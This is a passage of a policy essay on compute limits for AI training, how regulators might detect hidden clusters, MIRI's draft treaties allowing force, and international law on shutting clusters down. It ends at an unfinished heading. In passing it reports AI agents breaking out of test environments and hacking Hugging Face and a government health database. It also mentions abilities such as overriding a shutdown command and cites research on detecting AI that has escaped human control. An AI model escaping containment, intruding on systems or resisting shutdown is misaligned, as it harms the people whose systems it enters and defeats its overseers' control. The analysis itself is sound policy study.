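Progress may since have sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) contains OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

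The compute needed for a given ability may not be falling seven times as fast, because a developer can lower its loss with better methods or with more chips, and only better methods help somebody who has few chips. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had probably applied two years of delayed research all at once, on hardware it had previously been unable to use well. If so, the jump came partly from scale and may not continue. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration.

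The loss is also only one measure of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability measures show no such break. METR's researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use extra output, which might explain the gap. Gains at a leading laboratory also may not carry over to a small hidden cluster. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which the efficiency gains grew with model size.

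The new data are a reason to worry that the limit will have to fall faster than threefold a year, but they don't establish a new rate. If the rate were tenfold, the limit would fall from 16 chips to 0.6 of a chip in about 17 months instead of three years.

### From data centres to ordinary computers

Six-tenths of an H100 is about the computing power of a few high-end gaming graphics cards. To keep control of the same ability, a regulator would then have to monitor gamers, universities and small businesses. Alternatively, it could accept that it had lost control. It could also try to slow the research that makes algorithms more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose, but that would require monitoring researchers.

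Physical searches wouldn't work at this scale. About 100 H100s draw 100 kW, a typical load for a mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, concludes that detection has to shift from hardware consumption towards network traffic and the use of software tools. For a regulator looking for training runs, that would mean monitoring what people do on their computers. Such monitoring might be ineffective as well as intrusive. An experienced security engineer interviewed for the study described years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that".

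Searching for undeclared clusters seems useful only for a limited time. As long as dangerous training needs tens of thousands of chips, a few governments can look for it without bothering most people. Once it needs only a few dozen, governments will have to choose between far more intrusive policing and relying on other defences.

### False alarms and missed sites

Suppose investigators screen 1,325 large sites, the upper end of one estimate of the world's data centres above 10 MW, and five of them contain undeclared clusters. The screening catches 90% of those clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. These rates are invented but fairly generous. The investigators would flag four or five sites with clusters and 66 without, so a flagged site would have only about a 6% chance of containing one. If the five clusters were instead among 30,000 smaller sites, the same screening would reduce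 that chance to 0.3%.

A second method with the same error rates would raise the 6% to about 55% if its errors were independent of the first method's. The errors in power records and thermal images aren't independent, because the heat comes from the electricity, and a cryptocurrency mine would be a false positive in both. A report from somebody who has been inside the building adds much more to power records than a thermal image does.

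A 6% chance easily justifies an inspection. Inspectors could visit all 70 or so flagged sites, though most visits would take an afternoon and find nothing. But 6% is far too low to justify an air strike. The amount of evidence a government needs therefore depends on what it intends to do, which is a good reason to keep the people who search separate from the people who act. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation out of their analysis. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that can also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

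Detection can work without force. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits being offered covered only 15. FAS reports that the company began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints. But xAI was subject to American law and cared about its permit, unlike a hostile state running a secret project.

Because a search can miss sites, a government can't be sure that its rival has no hidden cluster, and an honest rival can't prove that it has none. Scher and colleagues fear that this suspicion could bring down an agreement even if nobody was cheating. It also tempts governments to act on weaker evidence, particularly when a large cluster could finish a training run before a dispute over access was resolved.

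### Evidence that can't be published

Anyone can buy a commercial satellite image and check a claim about cooling towers. A technician's secret report is harder to check, because publishing it could get the technician killed. It is also harder to trust, because the government that received it may want the cluster destroyed. In 2003 the United States presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong. Other governments will remember that when somebody asks them to believe a hidden cluster exists on evidence they can't check.

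Scher and colleagues propose a confidential unit within an international technical body to receive intelligence from every member state. Its staff could compare reports from rival agencies, which is better than relying on one agency's summary. But they would see only what the agencies chose to share, and an agency might withhold a report that cleared the suspect. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on doing their own checks anyway.

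The safest way to use a secret tip is to choose where to inspect. If the inspectors find 100,000 chips, nobody needs to know who told them where to look. A wrong tip does little harm, because the inspectors will find a paper mill and the accusation can be dropped. This doesn't work if the host refuses entry. The refusal is public, but a state may have innocent reasons for keeping foreigners out of a military site, so the accuser must again ask others to trust its tip.

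### The six questions

1. Who agreed to it? Satellites need nobody's consent, and neither do spies. Inspectors need the host's, which it may have given years earlier in a treaty and now regret.

2. Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? Until an inspector has seen the chips, it is a judgement by analysts, and the best-equipped analysts work for the governments with the most at stake.

3. Who acts? A search stops nothing by itself. The host state can close the site if it wants to. If the host owns the site, the choice passes to foreign governments.

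4. Could one actor do it alone? The United States or China could do most of the searching without help. A small country can buy images but would have to borrow the rest of its evidence from a larger one.

5. Does it reach those who refused? It does so better than location checks or locks on chips. Huawei's chips at Horinger answer to no American server, yet a research group abroad could estimate how many there were.

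6. Can it be undone? A government can withdraw a mistaken accusation. It can't protect an informant whose name has come out, and an agency that reveals how it found one site may not be able to find the next one the same way.

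## A draft treaty that inspects its members and allows force against others

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to settle in advance what countries may do once investigators have found an undeclared cluster. Members would let inspectors into their data centres, and any member could attack a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence, whether or not the host country had joined.

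The treaty has two versions, both from 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's writers warn that they are not policymakers and don't know international law well. Scher and colleagues published a revised text that November, with notes on each article. Both set the same limits on training, but the book's draft gives authority to a new world agency, while the November draft gives it to the United States and China.

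### What members accept

Companies in a member state may train any model below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state has to report each run before it starts, supply the training code and let officials see the data under supervision. Officials can ask for copies of the model as it develops, and can order a pause if its abilities worry them. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than the computing used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

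The draft treaty caps further training of existing models at a lower level, 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments can't take back the many that are public, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

Members also have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of large data centres keep them and admit inspectors, but the university might have to move its servers into a bigger, monitored building and use them remotely. Members update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and count a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. They have 120 days to find and register everything, which is hard to reconcile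 with MIRI's own search timetable, which allows two years for the smallest clusters.

At registered sites, inspectors check what the chips are doing. One method is for the owner to connect the chips with slow cables. Training sends far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so the chips can still serve customers but can't train a large model. Inspectors can also repeat some of the declared work and see whether the results match. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off.

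### What 16 chips can do

The limit of 16 is low because an unregistered cluster shouldn't be able to complete a forbidden run in a reasonable time. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

so they need about 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues give half that time, because they assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

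| Limit | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: report the run | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP: ban on further training of old models | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on training new models | 4 years | 2 years |

The last limit looks safe for now, because breaking it would take two to four years, too long to be worth the wait. The middle limit, on further training, does not look safe, because somebody with half a million dollars could download a public model and exceed the limit within five months, using only hardware that the treaty lets them keep unregistered. The book describes eight chips, half the current allowance, as clearly safe, and the November notes mention the same number as a possible future limit, but that would only double the times.

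A cheat could also put 16 chips in each of ten buildings, link them over the internet and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 146 days. Under the treaty, chips that work together count as one cluster, however slow their connection, so this would be illegal. But somebody would have to notice it, which is one reason the drafts restrict research on training methods that spread the work over many sites.

In both drafts, the agency's director-general can change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer. This makes sense if someone discovers a much more efficient algorithm, but it also means that a company's training run could be legal when it starts and violate the treaty a day later.

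### Fifteen states or two

If a member suspects an undeclared cluster in another member state, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Under the book's draft, this needs a majority of eight votes on a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) always have seats, and the other ten go to elected members from different regions. Each council member has one vote, with no vetoes. Once the council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site, during which officials may watch the building and search anyone who leaves. A day is too short to remove 100,000 chips but long enough to drive away with a few dozen. Both the accuser and the accused have to approve the inspectors, and a country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

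The November draft replaces this council with the United States and China, which may later admit others. They decide by consensus, so either can block an inspection on its own territory. To compensate, each also verifies compliance through its own intelligence agencies, and the treaty's technical body must share everything it learns with both.

| Decision | Book's draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
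| Ordering a challenge inspection | 8 of 15 council members | The US and China together |
| Approving a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency, whose silence for 30 days normally counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, each in writing |
| Amending the treaty | Any member can block | The US and China together |
| Switching off chips remotely | Not mentioned | Among the methods the council may use |
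| Condemning a wrongful attack | A majority of the council | The US and China together |

The rule on amendments matters most for consent, because a country that joins the treaty also accepts whatever changes the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, later make. Suppose Brazil joins under the November draft and registers its clusters. Five years later, the United States and China amend the treaty so that new AI chips go only to countries on the council. Brazil may comment, but the two countries don't have to act on its comments, and the amendment takes effect without Brazil's agreement.

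Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that fewer vetoes make it easier to respond quickly. They are probably right that the superpowers would prefer it. Under the book's draft, eight other states could send inspectors into American laboratories 20 times a year, and it is hard to imagine the US Senate ratifying that. But the smaller council makes the November draft less acceptable to all other countries. If the two rivals fall out, they may be unable to approve anything, including an inspection in a third country that both suspect.

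### Article XII

If rules and inspections fail, Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions". A member needs "credible evidence" that somebody in a member state or a non-party is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. It may then sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or disable or destroy its hardware by military force.

Force is supposed to come last, after trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or when time is short, a member can skip all of these. A member that uses force has to limit harm to civilians where practicable and publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and if it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed,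 it can call for sanctions or make the attacker give up AI hardware.

The treaty lets a member attack without a vote. The council can recommend a Protective Action when it finds a violation, but a member may also act on its own judgement. Under the treaty's dispute procedure, the accused must explain itself within five days, which Scher and colleagues hope is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

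Under Article II, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the evidence doesn't have to show that anyone wants to build it. A new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would qualify. On a strict reading, so might an unreported training run of 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips can finish in two weeks. The draft sets the limits well below the level at which its drafters expect AI to become dangerous, because nobody knows exactly where that level is. This caution is sensible in a rule that triggers an inspection, but much harder to defend in one that triggers an air strike. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher acknowledged that harmless AI work can be hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

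Article XII reads almost the same in both drafts, but the change of council makes the review of attacks much weaker. Under the book's draft, a majority can condemn an attack, and the council reports every attack to a conference of all the members. The November draft has no such conference, and it lets the United States block a finding that its own attack was wrong, for example if it bombed a data centre in Vietnam.

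MIRI points out, correctly, that states were attacking perceived threats long before any modern treaty. Article XII therefore mainly adds a promise by the other members not to treat a qualifying attack as aggression or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They don't have to join in, but they mustn't obstruct reasonable measures. The promise binds even a member whose data centre has been destroyed, and it reduces the risk to the attacker whether or not the attack is justified. Non-parties have made no such promise, so an attacker has the least protection against escalation when it strikes one, which is when it would need that protection most.

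### Where consent ends

The coalition must "act as needed to ensure cooperation from non-signatories", Scher and colleagues wrote when they announced the November draft. Members first apply pressure by restricting chip sales. They normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-party. They also need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips, which the treaty defines as those made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer. That includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. A non-party could still rent AI computing from monitored data centres in member states, though members could ban this too, according to the November notes.

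MIRI presents access to chips as a reward for joining, which is a fair description for a country that has none. But Article I allows only members to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If a country that already uses 5,000 such chips to forecast the weather did not sign, members would consider it to have lost the right to own them.

Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, is an awkward case because many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States. A similar declaration would presumably keep it from being treated as a non-party to the AI treaty.

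Leaving the treaty is harder than never joining. A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or destroy all its registered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it is a non-party and remains open to attack. Scher and colleagues admit that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

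A shorter notice period might serve members better. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a compute limit like MIRI's and recommends four months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that wants to stay ahead has to be free of the limit by then. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

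Finke's period lets a member escape before an outsider overtakes it, while MIRI's gives everyone else time to disarm the member that is leaving. MIRI's choice follows if one successful project could kill everybody. But under MIRI's rules, a government that suspects its rival of cheating would have to give up its own chips before leaving, and would then face that rival without any. It would do better to stay in the treaty and cheat as well. Finke warns that members become more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and this seems a clear example.

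### From a magazine article to a treaty clause

The proposal to attack a country that never joined goes back at least to March 2023, when thousands of people were signing an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to track every GPU sold and to keep lowering the limit on training as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

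Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan was likely to cause. Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a country shouldn't be able to protect a forbidden data centre merely by threatening nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike. He granted that most treaties bind only their signatories and that an alliance that threatens outsiders is extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

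A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Israel had been right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor but rejected the comparison. No treaty had authorised the strike, and the reader knew of none that allows force against a non-signatory that hasn't attacked anyone. This matters for Article XII because one frightened state's decision to bomb a neighbour's reactor doesn't show that dozens of states would sign a treaty permitting one another to do the same.

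Article XII is more careful than Yudkowsky's article in TIME. It requires evidence, a public statement and a review, and it adds hacking and seizure to the options. It is also broader, covering members as well as outsiders. It has no provision on how to treat a target with nuclear weapons, although that part of Yudkowsky's article alarmed people most.

A later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, gives a reason for writing such threats into law. When a state has a monopoly on violence, people know where force will come from and can learn the rules for avoiding it. MIRI's published limits would help in this way, because a government could know that 10²⁴ FLOP was the threshold. But Article XII doesn't create a monopoly. If a hundred states joined, each could decide for itself what counted as credible evidence, and any one of them could attack a country that had satisfied the other 99.

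A treaty can set a similar compute limit without any such article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Members declare their large concentrations of hardware and regularly test emergency plans for halting a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. If they suspect somebody is building highly dangerous AI, they report it to the UN Security Council. They settle disputes with one another by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave after six months without handing over their chips. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, when nearly every country would still be a non-party, and it contains no clause on using force against non-parties.

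Miotti would leave the hardest case roughly as it is today. The Security Council would discuss the cluster, one of the five permanent members might veto any action, and a sufficiently worried state might then act alone without authorization under the treaty. A small country that fears being bombed on a pretext should prefer this arrangement. Someone who thinks one hidden cluster could kill everyone will find it inadequate, because it relies on the Security Council, where any of the states most likely to build superintelligence could veto action.

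### Is the danger worth the risk of war?

MIRI defends Article XII by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so a country can't claim that its data centres are its own affair. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They think a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as many treaties do, but they prefer to state it because a clear threat deters better and a written one can include limits.

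How much force this argument justifies depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. Let c be the chance that a suspected site really contains a forbidden project, and r the chance that the project would kill everyone if left alone. As an illustration, suppose that an air strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, an expected loss of 10 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the strike saves more lives than it costs if

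c × r × 8 billion > 10 million.

If r is 10%, c only has to exceed 1.25%, so a government could bomb a building on evidence that was almost 99% likely to be wrong. A site with a 6% chance of containing a cluster, like those in the earlier screening example, would easily exceed that threshold. If r is 0.1%, c would have to exceed 125%, so even certainty would not justify the strike.

The lower figure seems closer to the truth for most violations, given how cautiously MIRI set the limits. A strike also looks worse when an inspection or sanctions might still work. But no inspector can measure r, and the government deciding whether to attack will use its own estimate. Article XII requires Protective Actions to be "necessary and proportionate", but what a government considers proportionate can range from almost nothing to almost anything, depending on whether it believes extinction is at stake.

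A government could also pretend to believe that a rival's AI hardware is dangerous, since bombing it would bring an economic and military advantage even if it was harmless. Article XII forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for conquest, regime change or other military aims, but this is hard to enforce when the attacker benefits just from destroying the permitted target. Destroying the suspected site may also prevent investigators from ever finding out what the chips were doing.

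The controls on research could be abused in a different way. Both drafts forbid people to conduct, fund, teach or publish banned AI research, and both would monitor where former AI researchers work. The book's draft would also track their whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while around 70,000 people attend the top conferences. A repressive government could easily use such rules to watch or imprison a troublesome scientist and say that a treaty required it. The November draft drops the tracking and lets a researcher's own government oversee foreign interviews to prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from foreign officials but makes it riskier to report a secret project at home.

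Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the treaty in authoritarian ways. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. They also note that governments already conduct extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. The treaty compares well with the present course as long as it works. If it collapsed after 20 years, the race to superintelligence would resume, and member governments would still have the means to watch researchers. A limit like Miotti's is another alternative to an unrestrained race. It would also slow the concentration of power and would give governments fewer opportunities for abuse than the treaty, though it would do less to stop a determined cheat.

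The most common objection is that governments won't sign. When the November paper appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will did not exist. MIRI answers that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could bring it about quickly. In the meantime, the United States and China could take smaller steps, such as a promise not to use AI to attack power grids, a hotline between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Those steps seem worth taking even if the full treaty never follows. But if a crisis produces the treaty, governments will write its rules on credible evidence when they are most frightened and least inclined to require much evidence.

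### The six questions, for members and for non-parties

1. Who agreed to it? A member did, although under the November draft it also agreed to future amendments that it can't block. A non-party agreed to nothing, and the members apply their limits to it anyway. Whether international law lets them do so is a separate matter.

2. Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? For a member it is normally the council, after an explanation and perhaps an inspection, unless another member decides that it can't wait. For a non-party it can be any member that believes its own intelligence. The council may ask a non-party for information, but the non-party has no duty to reply.

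3. Who acts? A member has to halt illegal training on its own territory, so its own police and courts would probably deal with most cases. Against a non-party, the first to act would be the customs officers and banks of the member states. After them would come the hackers or the air force of whichever state was willing.

4. Could one actor do it alone? Inspecting a member takes eight votes or the agreement of both superpowers. Attacking takes one government, whether the target has joined or not. In practice only a few states could carry out such an attack, and hardly any would try it against a cluster in the United States or China. A single strike falls well short of a pivotal act, but a powerful state that was ready to repeat it against every new cluster on Earth would come close, and Article XII would give it permission.

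5. Does it reach those who refused? It is designed to, more openly than a location check or a lock on a chip. A member that changes its mind doesn't escape either, since it loses its hardware and stays a possible target. The exception is likely to be a non-party with nuclear weapons, which other states may be too afraid to attack.

6. Can it be undone? The treaty has no end date. Members can raise the limits once they trust the science, but under the November draft either superpower could keep them in place for ever by withholding its consent. Finke would instead fix a period after which a new organisation, set up at the start, lays down the conditions for relaxing the limits. A non-party can end its exclusion from the chip trade by joining. That won't bring back a data centre that somebody has already bombed, or anyone who was working in it.

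## Who may lawfully order a cluster shut down: national law, the Security Council and self-defence

Article XII of MIRI's draft would let any member attack an undeclared cluster, but members can't make an attack on a non-member lawful by agreeing to it among themselves. Under international law, a government may close a data centre on its own territory without the owner's consent, but it needs either authorisation from the UN Security Council or a good claim of self-defence to bomb one abroad without the host state's consent.

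### Closing a cluster at home

On its own territory, a government can license, inspect or shut down a data centre without asking any other state. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill, not yet law, that would make extensive use of these powers. According to their summary, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as overriding a shutdown command.

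People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the firm. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before starting work on a system and get approval before releasing it.

Suppose a company in Texas kept training during the pause. Under ordinary American procedure, investigators would get a search warrant, a judge could order the machines switched off, and prosecutors would have to convince a jury before anybody went to prison. This is coercion backed by armed officers. But unlike the owner of a cluster bombed by a foreign air force, the company can argue its case before a judge who doesn't work for the agency, it can appeal, and its owners can campaign to change the law.

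The bill's weak point is its definition, which covers any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than MIRI's, and a prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already meet it. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A limit in FLOP would be much safer from that challenge, though it measures danger less directly.

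The ban would apply only inside the United States. Abroad, the bill only commits the country to seeking agreements and using tools such as export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. They have a point if a Chinese company would catch up as quickly as Scher and colleagues expect.

Other countries do have some claim against a careless host. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State, ruling that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious harm in another. That supports MIRI's argument that a dangerous data centre is not only its host's concern. But the tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can supply before a training run has injured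 anyone. Even with such evidence, a neighbour could demand compensation or suspend a trade agreement, but it could not lawfully bomb the data centre.

### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council can act before anybody has been hurt. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, its 15 members decide what counts as a threat to the peace, a term the Charter doesn't define. In 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, so it could presumably apply it to a training run.

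Article 40 would then allow the Council to demand a temporary step, such as a pause while inspectors visit. Under Article 41 it could order every state to stop trading with the host or to cut its communications, which might leave a data centre without spare chips or an internet connection. If the Council thought such measures inadequate, Article 42 would allow it to use armed force. It has no army, so in practice it authorises willing states to fight.

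Every UN member has promised in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and this promise overrides its other treaties. The Council can therefore lawfully impose rules on a country that never joined an AI treaty. In 1991, when Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, the Council ordered it to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors destroyed a great deal, though Iraq obstructed them for years.

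A Security Council decision needs nine votes and no vote against from the five permanent members. A country must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it may vote on enforcement. The United States could therefore veto an order to close Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and China could do the same for Horinger. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend action under a procedure it adopted in 1950, but its recommendations are not binding.

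The Security Council may also act too slowly to stop a training run. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 was about as clear a breach of the peace as the Council has ever faced. The Council imposed sanctions after four days but took 119 days to authorise force, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

The Council can avoid some of this delay by making rules in advance. Early in 2004 it emerged that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had been selling weapons technology abroad. That April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which ordered every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which had joined the NPT. Pakistan, then a Council member, complained about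 the Council acting as a legislature but voted in favour.

A Security Council resolution similar to Resolution 1540 could order every state to register large clusters and forbid private training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This would take one vote, whereas a treaty might need 190 ratifications. It would help most with companies that move their chips to countries with few rules. It would do much less about a secret government project, because Resolution 1540 is aimed at private groups and does not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 collects reports and offers help but can't punish anyone. The resolution's supporters also assured other governments that it did not authorise force.

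### The Baruch Plan

The United States once tried to remove the veto from this kind of decision. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the American government, presented a plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage, from uranium mines onwards, and license the harmless uses. The idea came from an earlier American report, which argued that it would make inspection easier. If no one but the authority could run dangerous plants, inspectors who found a national one wouldn't have to work out what it was for.

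Baruch added swift punishment for offenders. He told the commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier report, thought this would only drive the Soviet Union away, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. Under Baruch's timetable, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up its own attempt to build a bomb. Most members of the authority would probably have been friendly to Washington.

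The commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin may never have intended to stop developing a bomb, in which case no wording would have saved the plan. But even a Soviet government that sincerely wanted international control would have had good reason to refuse this version, because it would have left the United States as the only country that knew from experience how to make a bomb.

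One of MIRI's two drafts has no vetoes, so either superpower might refuse to join. The other lets each superpower block decisions, which makes it useless against either one that cheats.

### Self-defence against a training run

A state that can't get the Council's approval may claim self-defence. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has dealt with the matter. Some lawyers take those words literally, but many governments think a state may also strike first if an attack is imminent.

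The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and set fire to it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel advising the UN secretary-general accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but said that it should take evidence of a more distant danger to the Security Council.

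A government that wanted to bomb a training cluster would find more support in the principles that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012. One factor in them is whether a state is likely to have another chance to act. The government could argue that the training run will finish in three weeks, that the model may copy itself around the world within hours, and that nobody will be able to stop it afterwards.

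Self-defence is a response to an armed attack, and here nobody is attacking. The company wants to sell a product, and the host state wants the jobs and tax revenue. An accident isn't an armed attack, however many people it might kill. The self-defence claim would be stronger if the host planned to use the AI to disable its rivals' weapons, but the threat would still depend on the run succeeding, the model being powerful enough, and the host actually using it that way. A state could make the same last-chance argument about almost any rival's new weapons factory.

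AI systems have already caused harm across borders, though nothing close to an armed attack. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia could reasonably protest or open a criminal investigation in response. A run that has harmed nobody is even further from an armed attack than these intrusions.

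A state can also plead necessity if breaking a rule was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. An example is Britain's bombing in 1967 of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker wrecked off Cornwall, to burn its oil before it reached the beaches. No government protested. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. Human extinction is as grave as a peril can be, but researchers disagree about whether it would happen at all, let alone for certain. Necessity also can't excuse aggression against another state. It might more plausibly excuse deleting a half-trained model by hacking, without damaging anything else, since governments disagree about whether that counts as force.

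A treaty signed by many states doesn't change this. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms an old rule that a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't consented to it. Members can agree in advance to some interference among themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows it to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but the members must decide this together rather than act alone. Article XII might therefore survive a legal challenge from a member, but is unlikely to survive one from a non-member. MIRI prefers to threaten non-parties openly, but Article 2(4) also covers threats, so a published promise to bomb them may itself break the Charter.

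### The Osirak precedent

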